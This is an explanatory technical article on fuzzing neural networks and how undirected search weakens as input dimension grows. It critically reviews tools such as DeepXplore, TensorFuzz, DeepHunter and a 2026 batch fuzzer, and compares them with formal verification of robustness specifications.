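# Fuzzing neural networks, why it weakens as inputs grow larger, and the formal verification alternatives

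## Background: fuzzing, neural networks and what it means to verify one

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many automatically varied inputs and checking each result for a failure. Programmers have fuzzed ordinary software since the late 1980s, and researchers later applied the method to neural networks, the layered numerical functions used for image recognition and many other tasks. Formal verification uses a computer to seek a mathematical proof that no input in a stated region makes the network fail. Fuzzing takes much less computation and finds real errors, but a run that finds nothing proves very little. Undirected sampling also becomes less and less likely to hit a rare failure as the number of independently varying input values grows.

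### Fuzzing ordinary programs

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how fuzzing began. One of the researchers was working from home over a phone line during a storm, and noise on the line kept inserting stray characters into the commands, which unexpectedly crashed standard programs. So the three wrote a generator of random characters, named it fuzz, and fed streams of up to 100,000 characters to 88 programs across seven versions of UNIX. Roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung.

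Every fuzzer needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output counts as a failure. The original fuzzing study used a simple one, in which a program fails if it crashes or loops forever. A sorting program that returned its list in the wrong order would have passed. But this rule works on any program, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance. It also still catches bugs in mature software. When Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the exercise three decades later in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2020), 9 of 74 utilities failed on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS, somewhat higher rates than in the group's studies of 1995, 2000 and 2006.

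Most programs reject purely random input early. A program that reads image files checks the first few bytes, finds them invalid and stops, so the code after that check never runs. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, gets past this by using feedback. It starts from seeds, which are existing valid inputs, and makes small mutations to them: it flips bits, adds small integers, deletes or duplicates blocks, or splices two files together. Code added to the tested program records which jumps each run makes from one block of instructions to another. AFL queues a mutated input for further mutation if it causes a jump that no earlier input caused or markedly changes how often a jump occurs, and discards it otherwise.

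Tracking jumps between blocks distinguishes runs that tracking blocks alone would treat as the same. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a later run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same code, but the second contains the new jumps B to D, D to C and C to E, so AFL keeps the input that produced it.

AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which its maintainers inherited from the original AFL, reports how much the feedback matters. The test fuzzed GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files, starting from only a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code, while AFL reached 1,765 with a comparable number of runs. AFL also built a valid list of edits with four separate parts, where blind fuzzing had managed only the first four bytes of one. A blind fuzzer has to guess the whole file format at once, while AFL keeps each partial success and has to guess only the next step. The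 document's evidence on actual bugs is weaker. In a second comparison, AFL's full method found a single crash and the other methods found none.

AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes the tool as a brute-force fuzzer, even though it uses feedback. It recommends more than 500 runs a second and says users should expect most jobs to last days or weeks. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, AFL spends most of its effort on paths that are easy to reach, although vulnerabilities often sit in error-handling code that seldom runs.

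### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds up the results together with a constant. In most of the networks discussed here, the neuron then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the list of constants. Training sets the weights and constants. The last layer usually produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

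Take a camera with two pixels, whose brightness values x₁ (left) and x₂ (right) lie between 0 and 1, and a network that should report which side is brighter. Two neurons are enough:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the score for "left"
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the score for "right"

For the image (0.6, 0.4), the first neuron outputs 0.2 and the second outputs ReLU(−0.2) = 0, so the label is "left". For (0.3, 0.8), the outputs are 0 and 0.5, so the label is "right".

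Real networks do the same thing on a larger scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual contest in which research groups run their verifiers on a shared set of problems. The smaller test cases include the ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions and have 300 neurons in six layers. The larger ones include VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants).

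Code coverage would give AFL little guidance on the two-pixel network, because every image goes through the same two subtractions, two ReLUs and final comparison. One image of each label exercises every instruction, so AFL would discard almost every later image as a repeat. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) makes the same point about full-sized networks. The software that runs these networks contains many branches, but most depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input. An unusual case often has its own lines of code in an ordinary program, but in a network it only changes the numbers that the same lines process. Builders of network fuzzers therefore had to invent coverage measures based on neuron values, and researchers dispute whether those measures help find failures.

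The crash oracle is also of little use for neural networks. An image classifier given a picture of static will normally return a label, just as it does for a photograph of a cat, so testers need another definition of failure.

### Specifications

A specification does this job. It is a precise statement of the form:

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies Y

Here f is the network, X is a region of inputs and Y is a condition on the output. In the standard case X is a small box around one image. Let x⁰ be an image that the network labels c, and let ε (epsilon) be the perturbation radius, the largest change that the specification allows to any single value. Then:

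- X contains every x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel value i
- Y requires the score for c to be higher than the score for every other label

So the label must not change when each pixel value moves by at most ε, in any combination. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general definition, in which a network is safe for an input and a region around it if every point in the region gets the same class as the input. The region can also be a range of aircraft states, as it is for ACAS Xu, where the condition concerns the turn advisory.

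A proof for the two-pixel network takes only a few lines. For the image (0.6, 0.4), labelled "left", with ε = 0.05, the left pixel can fall no lower than 0.55 and the right pixel can rise no higher than 0.45, so x₁ − x₂ is never below 0.1. The score for "left" is therefore at least 0.1 everywhere in the box, and the score for "right" is 0. This proves that the network labels all of the infinitely many images in the box "left", without running it on any of them.

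If ε is 0.11, the new box includes the image (0.49, 0.51) at one corner. That image's label is "right", so the specification is false.

The value of such a proof depends on the specification. Huang and colleagues observe that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the ideal is to match what a person would see. The box stands in for the set of pictures that a person would label the same way, and someone has to choose its size. A proof for one box does not cover a rotated copy of the picture or the next picture in the data set. If the network mislabels the original picture, the proof guarantees only that it gives every picture in the box the same wrong label.

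### Counterexamples and proofs

A counterexample is an input in the region, such as (0.49, 0.51), that produces an output violating the specification. The more familiar term, adversarial example, refers to an input that differs slightly from a correctly classified one, often too slightly for a person to notice, but gets a different label. Huang and colleagues show photographs of cars that a well-trained network labels bird, frog, airplane and horse after small changes. An adversarial example inside the box is a counterexample to the robustness specification. A counterexample for ACAS Xu is an aircraft situation in which the network gives a bad advisory, and it can arise without anyone tampering with the input.

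Falsification is the search for a counterexample, which would show that the specification is false. Fuzzing is one way to search. Another is gradient search, which uses the network's derivatives to choose input changes that push the output towards failure. If the search finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist. Formal verification tries to prove that none does.

A verifier is sound if it never calls a false specification true, and complete if it can settle every question given enough time. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, is sound but incomplete. It runs a short gradient search, then computes guaranteed limits on the outputs, and returns "unknown" if those limits are too loose to decide the matter. SobolBox, another entrant, is closer to a fuzzer. It samples the region, refines the most promising samples, and reports a specification as proved when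 none of the outputs it reached comes close enough to a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. They are unsound because an output that the search never reached could still break the specification.

VNN-LIB, the standard file format for these problems, describes a counterexample rather than the property to be proved. For the second two-pixel case, the file would describe an image with x₁ between 0.49 and 0.71, x₂ between 0.29 and 0.51, and a score for "right" at least as high as the score for "left". The verifier returns either such an image or "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means none exists.

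Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that verifiers often treat networks as exact arithmetic on real numbers, while a deployed network rounds its results to finite precision. A proof about the exact version does not necessarily hold for the deployed one. Odena and Goodfellow cite this gap as a reason to fuzz, because a fuzzer runs the actual software.

### Why passed tests do not add up to a proof

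Suppose a tester who doesn't know about the corner at (0.49, 0.51) samples the larger box at random. The failures fill a triangle that covers 1/242 of the box's area. A hundred random tests will all pass about two times in three, even though the specification is false. Ten thousand tests would almost certainly find a failure, but the tester can't tell from a hundred passes whether the failing fraction is 1/242, a millionth or zero.

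A single counterexample, by contrast, is conclusive, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Under the competition rules set out by Ladner and colleagues, the burden of proof is therefore on the tool that reports a violation. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers run the network on the supposed counterexample, and the report stands only if the input breaks the specification.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on his remark, points out an exception. If a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. There are finitely many digital images of any given size. If each of the two pixels takes one of 256 brightness levels, there are 65,536 possible images, and a fuzzer that enumerates them at 500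 runs a second finishes in a little over two minutes. Fuzzing verifies a specification only when it tests every input in the region.

Enumeration is infeasible for networks in practical use. Huang and colleagues, who also treat pixels as whole-number steps, call a step-by-step search of the entire region exhaustive but impractical. The table gives the input dimension, which is the number of separate values in one input, for common cases. The last column assumes a very strict specification that lets each value move up or down by at most one brightness step out of 255. Each value then has at most three settings, so n values have at most 3ⁿ combinations.

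| Input | Input dimension | Digits in the number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft state | 5 | does not apply (not brightness values) |
| MNIST handwritten digit, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 375 |
| CIFAR photograph, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 1,466 |
| Photograph for VGGNet16, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 71,821 |
| Video clip of 16 such frames | 2,408,448 | 1,149,122 |

Even the five ACAS Xu inputs are hard to cover by testing. A grid with 1,000 points along each input has 10¹⁵ points. Testing them all would take about 32 years at a million runs a second, and the inputs between the points would still be untested.

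The input dimension can overstate the difficulty, because a specification may hold most of the values fixed. The VGGNet16 specifications in the competition range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values. The difficulty therefore depends on the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the input may vary. Random search works poorly when failures fill only a tiny share of the region, and for several common kinds of failure that share shrinks exponentially as the effective dimension grows. A huge number of possible inputs does not by itself make random search fail. If failures filled half of the region, a handful of samples would probably hit one, whether the region had five dimensions or two million.

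## How neural network fuzzers work and what their builders' experiments found

A coverage-guided fuzzer builds new tests from earlier ones, so past results affect which inputs it tries next, whereas random search draws each test independently. Fuzzers for neural networks follow much the same routine as AFL, but they measure coverage using neuron values instead of jumps between blocks of code.

### The fuzzing loop

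The loop below follows the one-input-at-a-time version that *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes as the common basis of several earlier tools.

```
pool = {starting seeds}
failures = {}
repeat until time runs out:
    choose a seed x from the pool
    x' = x + a mutation
    if x' has left the allowed region X, move it back inside
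    run the network on x' and record its output and neuron values
    if the oracle counts the output as a failure, add x' to failures
    if the neuron values raise the coverage score, add x' to the pool
    if neither happened, discard x'
```

When the region is a box, moving an input back inside (projection) is simple. The fuzzer sets any value above its upper limit to that limit, and any value below its lower limit to that limit.

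The two-pixel network shows the loop at work. Take again the false specification for the image (0.60, 0.40), whose box lets the left pixel range from 0.49 to 0.71 and the right pixel from 0.29 to 0.51. Suppose the fuzzer keeps an input if its pair of neuron outputs (h₁, h₂) lies more than 0.05 from every pair already in the pool. The starting seed has outputs (0.20, 0). With some luck in the mutations, a run could go like this:

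| Run | Seed | After mutation | After projection | Neuron outputs | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.53, 0.44) | no change | (0.09, 0) | left | keep: 0.11 from the nearest pair |
| 2 | (0.53, 0.44) | (0.55, 0.43) | no change | (0.12, 0) | left | discard: 0.03 from the nearest pair |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.44) | (0.47, 0.47) | (0.49, 0.47) | (0.02, 0) | left | keep: 0.07 from the nearest pair |
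| 4 | (0.49, 0.47) | (0.50, 0.53) | (0.50, 0.51) | (0, 0.01) | right | failure |

The fourth run disproves the specification. Without projection, the fuzzer would have recorded (0.50, 0.53), which also gets the label "right" but lies outside the box, so it would not have disproved the specification.

The pool helped here because each kept input was closer to the failing corner, so the last mutation needed to make only a small change to reach it. But the coverage rule doesn't take into account where that corner is. It would also have kept (0.70, 0.30), whose outputs are (0.40, 0), although that image is further from failure than the original seed.

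The best-known coverage measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold in at least one test. With a threshold of zero, it gives no guidance in this example, because every image labelled "left" activates only h₁ and coverage stays at 50% until the fuzzer has found a failure. In larger networks, coverage can rise more gradually before a failure is found, but the method still assumes that tests are more likely to reveal errors when they cover more of a network's behaviour. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, states this assumption. Independent researchers have since examined whether it holds.

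### Deciding what counts as a failure

A fuzzer produces thousands of new, unlabelled images. To tell whether the network's output for an image is wrong, the tester needs a correct answer to compare it with, but supplying correct answers is the job the network was built for. This is called the oracle problem. Paying people to label every mutated image would defeat the purpose of automating the search, so most network fuzzers use one of three substitutes for human labels.

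The most common check is that a harmless change to the input leaves the label the same. If a network labels a photograph "school bus" and a barely altered copy "ostrich", at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Robustness specifications take this form. Deciding which changes are harmless is difficult. For example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so the label should change.

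A tester can also run two networks built for the same task on the same altered image and count any disagreement as a failure. This allows larger changes to the image, because the networks should still agree even if its correct label has changed. But this method misses errors that both networks share, and a disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong.

A fuzzer can detect numerical errors without such a comparison. Dividing zero by zero returns NaN ("not a number"), which is never a valid score, so the fuzzer can flag it regardless of the image. Like the crash oracle, this check misses every case where the network returns an ordinary but wrong label.

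### DeepXplore: making networks disagree

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage together with a tool that searches for disagreements. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed that all of them give the same label, c. It picks one network at random and changes the seed so as to increase this quantity:

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

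The first two terms move the chosen network's prediction away from the label while keeping the other networks' predictions on it. The last term raises neuron coverage, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms. DeepXplore finds the changes by gradient search instead of mutating inputs blindly, as the original fuzz tool did.

The tool also makes only changes that could plausibly occur. It can brighten or darken a whole picture, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. When it tests Android malware detectors, it can only add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components, so that the altered app keeps working.

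Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five kinds of data, with 2,000 seeds for each network. The number of disagreements ranged from 789 for a malicious-PDF detector to 2,000 for each of the three Android detectors. One driving network steered left for a picture of a road and right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker copy. An ordinary laptop produced a failing input within about a second on average.

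These results show that disagreements were common and easy to reach with gradients, but not how much of the search was necessary. The experiments compared DeepXplore with randomly chosen test images and existing adversarial examples mainly on coverage, where it activated 34.4% more neurons than the random images and 33.2% more than the adversarial examples. They did not test whether random brightness changes would also find disagreements.

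The method also works less well when the networks are similar. Pei and colleagues paired a small digit classifier with variants trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find a first disagreement. It took 616 steps when they differed by 100 images, and found none within 1,000 steps when they differed by one.

### TensorFuzz: novelty without gradients

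Odena and Goodfellow considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy, citing an earlier finding that 25 random test images activate nearly every neuron in a digit classifier. Their tool, TensorFuzz, is closer to AFL. It treats the neuron values an input produces as a point and keeps the input if no stored point lies within a set distance, as in the worked example above. A fast approximate search finds the nearest stored point, and tracking only the final layer or the one before it is often enough. TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise, uses no derivatives, and is more likely to select recently added seeds.

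In the first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula that could produce NaNs. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the data set triggered the fault. TensorFuzz found an image that did in each of its ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. There is no obvious way to use gradient search here, because there is no measure of how close an ordinary number is to being NaN.

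The second experiment tested quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster or on smaller devices. A 32-bit digit classifier and its 16-bit version agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz still found images on which they disagreed close to about 70% of the seed images it tried, while random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. The search radius of 0.4 was generous because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a black pixel to become almost mid-grey.

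The third test ran each method for 24 hours on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. TensorFuzz made the model produce six of ten forbidden words, and random search only one. Both methods found prompts that made the model repeat a word too often, so coverage guidance wasn't needed to find this easier failure.

These experiments give the clearest support for coverage guidance of any by tool builders, because the baseline is a random search without it and the difference is large. However, they are small, and the image experiments used simple digit classifiers. The researchers had also planted the NaN fault themselves.

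### DLFuzz, DeepHunter and DeepSmartFuzzer

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task, which a tester may not have. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement by comparing a network's answer for the mutated image with its answer for the original. DLFuzz mutates the image by following the gradient of a sum that rises with the scores of the four runner-up labels and the activity of ten selected neurons, and falls as the original label's score rises. It keeps a mutated image as a new seed if it adds enough coverage and remains very close to the original.

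On six image classifiers, with 20 starting images each, DLFuzz produced on average 339% more failing inputs than DeepXplore, with changes to the images about 90% smaller. It took 20% less time per failing input on average, though on the largest network, ResNet50, it took 59% more. The higher count may simply reflect more failures around the same images, because DLFuzz can extract several from one image, whereas DeepXplore moves to the next image as soon as the networks it compares disagree. On the smallest digit classifier, DeepXplore found 20 failing inputs from 20 images and DLFuzz found 47.

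Unlike most of the other builders, Guo and colleagues tested their oracle, the assumption that a small change to a picture should not change its label. They inspected all 366 failing inputs and found none in which the change had made the picture show something else, so the assumption was sound for changes this small.

Larger changes make that assumption harder to defend. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses eight image operations, which change an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or shift, scale, shear or rotate it. A single mild operation rarely makes a picture unrecognisable, but a long chain of them can. DeepHunter therefore allows only one shift, scaling, shear or rotation in any chain. It allows repeated changes to pixel values, within a limit. If only a small share of the pixels has changed, each may change by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must stay within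 a fixed distance of its earlier value. The tester chooses that share and that distance, and so decides what counts as a failure.

DeepHunter selects and runs images in batches, because a network can process many at once, and favours batches it has seldom mutated. Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours on each of seven networks with each of six coverage measures, starting from images that the networks classified correctly. The total number of failing inputs across the seven networks ranged from about 19,500 with neuron coverage to about 54,200 with a measure based on the least active neurons.

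One of the 42 combinations shows how coverage guidance can stall. On the ResNet-20 network, with neuron coverage as the guide, DeepHunter found no failures. After 24 batches, nothing it generated raised the coverage score, so the pool stopped growing. Every later image was one mild change away from an image already in the pool, which was too little to alter the label. The experiment included no unguided version of DeepHunter, so it can rank the six measures against one another but can't show that any of them beats random mutation.

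Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019), in *DeepSmartFuzzer*, kept the idea of maximising coverage and replaced the random choice of mutations with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. DeepSmartFuzzer divides an image into nine regions. One "player" picks a region, the other picks a change in contrast, brightness or blur, and the reward is the resulting gain in coverage. The search repeats four steps:

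1. Follow the most promising branch of the tree of past choices.
2. Add a new choice at the end of it.
3. Complete the move with random choices and measure the coverage gain.
4. Credit that gain to every choice along the branch.

A branch's promise is v + e√(ln N / n), where v is its average gain so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and e is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose e is 1 and the parent has had 20 visits. A branch with an average gain of 0.5 after 16 visits scores about 0.93, and a branch with an average gain of 0.2 after 4 visits scores about 1.07. The search tries the second branch next, despite its lower average gain, because it has had fewer visits.

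The tree search achieved more coverage than the rival tools under most measures, and by far the most under TensorFuzz's own nearest-neighbour measure. On a small digit classifier, it reached 205 new regions of neuron values on average, compared with 29 for DeepHunter and fewer than one for TensorFuzz. Demir and colleagues had to write their own version of DeepHunter because the original was not public. They also raised TensorFuzz's distance threshold because every small mutation counted as new at the original setting.

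This search uses coverage as its reward, so a gain in coverage is expected. Failures were a by-product, making up between 6% and 18% of the generated inputs on the same digit classifier, depending on the coverage measure. Demir and colleagues gave no matching figures for the other two fuzzers, so it is unclear whether the extra coverage led to any extra failures.

### Batch fuzzing in 2026

Zhang and Sui's tool, published in June 2026, searches for counterexamples to formal specifications, including those in the VNN-LIB format. Its main innovation is speed, which it gains by working on up to 199 specifications for the same network at once. This saves time because a graphics processor can run a network on a hundred images together in far less than a hundred times the time for one. The fuzzer adds a layer in front of the network that moves every image back into its own box of allowed inputs,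 and another behind it that checks every output against its own condition. It can then choose seeds, mutate, run, check and score for the whole batch together.

The tool also adapts the size of its mutations to the specification. It multiplies an input value's range, the gap between its upper and lower limits, by a scale factor s to get the step size. Suppose s is 0.1 and a specification lets one value vary over a range of 0.2 and another over 0.02. The version that scales each value separately takes steps of 0.02 and 0.002. A simpler version uses the average range, 0.11, for both values, so its step of 0.011 is small for the first value but more than half the range of the second. The steps also grow each time the fuzzer returns to the same seed. A starting factor of 0.1 becomes 0.19 on the second visit and 0.27 on the third.

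For each batch the fuzzer draws one of three kinds of mutation:

- Gradient search (weight 0.5) starts from a random point near the seed and takes one or more steps in the direction that most increases the network's error.
- Boundary mutation (weight 0.2) adds or subtracts half a step from every value, with a random sign for each.
- Random mutation (weight 0.3) adds bell-curve noise with a typical size of half a step.

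Half of the mutation weight therefore goes to gradient search, which is a strong falsification method on its own. Zhang and Sui do not break down the failures by kind of mutation, so their results provide little evidence of what the undirected half could achieve alone.

They tested six networks, all with fewer than four million parameters. The batch fuzzer had 60 seconds for each network's whole set of specifications, while a sequential fuzzer had 60 seconds for each specification. The table gives the results for the version with per-value steps.

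| Test set | Specifications | Inputs per second, sequential | Inputs per second, batch | Failing inputs, sequential | Failing inputs, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | about 44 | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 199 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 199 | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

Zhang and Sui summarise this as up to 40 times the throughput and four times the violations, but the two figures come from different test sets. The fortyfold speed-up is on TinyImageNet, where the batch fuzzer found only 1.5 times as many failing inputs. The traffic-sign figures also conflict. In the table of leads over time, the batch fuzzer is about 34,600 failures ahead after an hour. That would mean the sequential fuzzer had found about 40,600 by then, more than twice the total reported for it elsewhere. If the table is right, the batch fuzzer found a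 little under twice as many failures as the sequential one.

The batch fuzzer found its first failure in between 0.06 and 1.2 seconds. The sequential fuzzer took 60.12, 60.14 and 60.18 seconds on the three test sets, in each case just over the 60-second limit for a single specification. Zhang and Sui attribute this to low throughput, but a program that logged its failures only at the end of each 60-second slot would produce the same numbers.

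The choice of baseline matters even more. Zhang and Sui wrote the sequential fuzzer themselves, because DeepHunter has no official public code and TensorFuzz has not been maintained since 2019. Using the same framework for both fuzzers isolates the effect of batching. But the sequential fuzzer processes one image at a time, while DeepHunter and TensorFuzz both process images in batches, according to their published descriptions. The fortyfold figure is therefore relative to a deliberately simple design, and the gap to either of those tools could be much smaller.

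The adaptive steps contributed little, partly because these specifications allow nearly the same range for every pixel. Per-value steps found between 2% and 9% more failing inputs than a single average step, and repeated runs at the same batch size showed no statistically significant difference. On TinyImageNet, per-value steps were 38% better with a starting factor of 0.05 and 16% worse with 0.3. Zhang and Sui credit most of the improvement to batching. A faster fuzzer runs more tests per minute, but it doesn't change how likely each test is to fail.

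### Failing inputs and distinct defects

Nearly all of these experiments measure success by counting failing inputs. In an ordinary program, two inputs that crash at the same line probably share a cause, and one repair may fix both. A network's failures can't be grouped this way because they don't trace back to a particular line of code. In the two-pixel example, the failing corner is a single small triangle, but a fuzzer could keep reporting new images from it indefinitely.

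DeepHunter's quantisation experiment shows that a fuzzer's defect count can greatly exceed the number of defects an engineer would recognise. Xie and colleagues rounded half of the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 16 bits and ran their stored test images through the rounded network. With one coverage measure they counted 58,796 "defects", all of which resulted from the single decision to round the weights.

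Pei and colleagues warned in 2017 that tiny changes to one failing image can yield any number of others with the same root cause. When they turned on the coverage term in DeepXplore, the number of disagreements in three trials fell by about a tenth, while the failing images moved further from their seeds. They took the greater distance as a sign of diversity. This is a reasonable but limited measure, because two images can lie far from a seed and still fail for the same reason.

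Zhang and Sui's fuzzer favours such repeats by design. It returns failing inputs to the pool and gives them a selection weight of 100, compared with 10 for an input that only adds coverage, so it often mutates images that already fail. On traffic signs it found about 1,700 failing inputs per specification, although one is enough to disprove a specification. The number of specifications disproved would be more informative, but the published tables don't give it.

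Retraining networks on the failing inputs offers some evidence that these inputs are worth finding. Pei and colleagues added 100 failing images to the training data of three digit classifiers, which raised accuracy by one to three percentage points more than adding random or adversarial images did. Guo and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 1.8% with 114 images from DLFuzz. Both experiments used small digit classifiers, and neither measured how many failures remained after retraining.

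These fuzzers are also limited by their seeds. DeepHunter starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, and DLFuzz and Zhang and Sui's tool both keep their mutations close to the originals. Such a search can find errors near the seeds, but it can't produce kinds of images that the seeds lack. If every seed for a driving network shows an open road in daylight, small changes to brightness or pixel values won't turn one into a junction at night, so the fuzzer would miss any failures at such junctions, even if the network failed at every one.

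## Mathematical results on random search in high dimensions

A black-and-white picture the size of an MNIST digit has 784 pixels with two possible values each, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, such pictures. That is too many to test, but the success of random search depends on how the share of failing inputs changes as the input dimension grows.

### Covering a region with tests

A tester might first try to leave no gaps. Take a box in which each of d values may move up or down by at most ε, and suppose every point in it should lie within δ of some test, where distance means the largest change to any single value. Each test then accounts for a small box of volume (2δ)^d, while the whole box has volume (2ε)^d. The small boxes must fill the large one, so the number of tests N satisfies:

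N ≥ (2ε)^d / (2δ)^d = (ε/δ)^d

A regular grid achieves this minimum when ε/δ is a whole number. Halving the grid's spacing multiplies the number of tests by 2^d, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST digit.

A full grid of passed tests proves nothing about the points in between unless something, such as a Lipschitz bound, limits how fast the output can change. Let the margin g(x) be the score for the correct label minus the highest other score, so that the network fails when g(x) is zero or less. L is a Lipschitz bound if, for any δ, changing every input value by at most δ changes the margin by at most Lδ. Suppose the grid is fine enough that every input can be reached from some test by changing each value by at most δ. If every test has a margin greater than Lδ, the margin can't reach zero anywhere between the tests, so a finite number of tests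 proves the specification.

In the two-pixel network the margin is x₁ − x₂, and L is 2 because each pixel can contribute a change of δ. The margin at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.2. Within a radius of 0.05 it can change by at most 0.1, so a single test at the centre proves the specification for the whole box. Within a radius of 0.11 it could change by 0.22, so the same test no longer proves the specification, which is in fact false at that radius.

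With many inputs, a small increase in the perturbation radius can take this method from needing one test to needing an infeasible number. If the margin is m at every test, one test covers any radius below m/L, in any dimension. At a radius of 1.5m/L, a grid needs two tests along each direction, or 2^d in all. L also adds up the influence of all the input values, so it tends to grow with d, and finding a valid L for a trained network is itself a verification problem.

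### The chance of hitting a failure

Random search doesn't try to cover the region. It only has to land in the failing part once. If failures fill a fraction p of the region, each independent sample misses with probability 1 − p, and all N samples miss with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each random sample has a small probability p of failing, the chance of finding at least one failure reaches one half at about 0.69/p samples, and the first failure takes 1/p samples on average. The dimension d matters only if it affects p, and whether it does depends on the shape of the failing part of the input space.

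The calculation is simplest when a flat boundary separates the inputs that pass from those that fail. Let r be the shortest Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) from the image to the boundary. Suppose the tester samples uniformly on a sphere of radius 2r around the image. The failing part of the sphere is the cap that the boundary cuts off.

To find its share, divide each sample's displacement by 2r and let t be the component that points straight at the boundary. It lies between −1 and 1, and the sample fails if t is at least 1/2. All points with the same t form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²) and one dimension fewer. The size of that smaller sphere is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2), and the slant of the surface adds a factor of 1/√(1 − t²). The density of t is therefore proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), which gives:

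p = [integral of (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) from 1/2 to 1] / [the same integral from −1 to 1]

For d = 5 the exponent is 1. The upper integral is 5/24 and the lower one is 4/3, so p = 5/32, or 0.156. For large d, nearly all of the upper integral comes from values of t just above 1/2, where 1 − t² is 3/4, and the ratio is close to:

p ≈ (0.80/√d) × (3/4)^((d−1)/2)

For d = 784, the base-10 logarithm of p is −50.46. The power of 3/4 contributes 391.5 × (−0.12494) = −48.91, and the factor in front contributes −1.55. For d = 150,528, the two contributions are −9,403.3 and −2.7.

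| Input dimension d | Failing share p of the sphere | Average number of tests to the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.156 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 784 | 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 3,072 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁹³ |
| 150,528 | 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁶ | 10⁹⁴⁰⁶ |

A computer that had run a billion random tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. Even on an input as small as an MNIST digit, that many tests would have almost no chance of finding a failure.

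This happens because a random step is spread over all d directions. The squared components of the scaled displacement add up to 1, so their average is 1/d and t is typically about 1/√d. For d = 5 that is 0.45, close to the 0.5 needed. For d = 784 it is 0.036, so t would have to be 14 times its typical size to reach 0.5.

A tester can compensate by taking larger steps. In high dimensions, t roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. For 1% of the samples to fail, the sphere therefore needs a radius of about r√d/2.33, which is 12r for d = 784 and 167r for d = 150,528. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the required noise grows in proportion to √d for every linear classifier. In their test of a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten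 4s from 5s, the smallest change that switched the label averaged 0.08 in size, while random noise had to reach 0.97 to switch it about 1% of the time. The ratio is 12, as the formula predicts for 784 pixels.

### The same calculation for a box

Robustness specifications usually use a box instead of a sphere. The box's corners lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its centre, which grows as pixels are added, so the result for the sphere doesn't automatically carry over.

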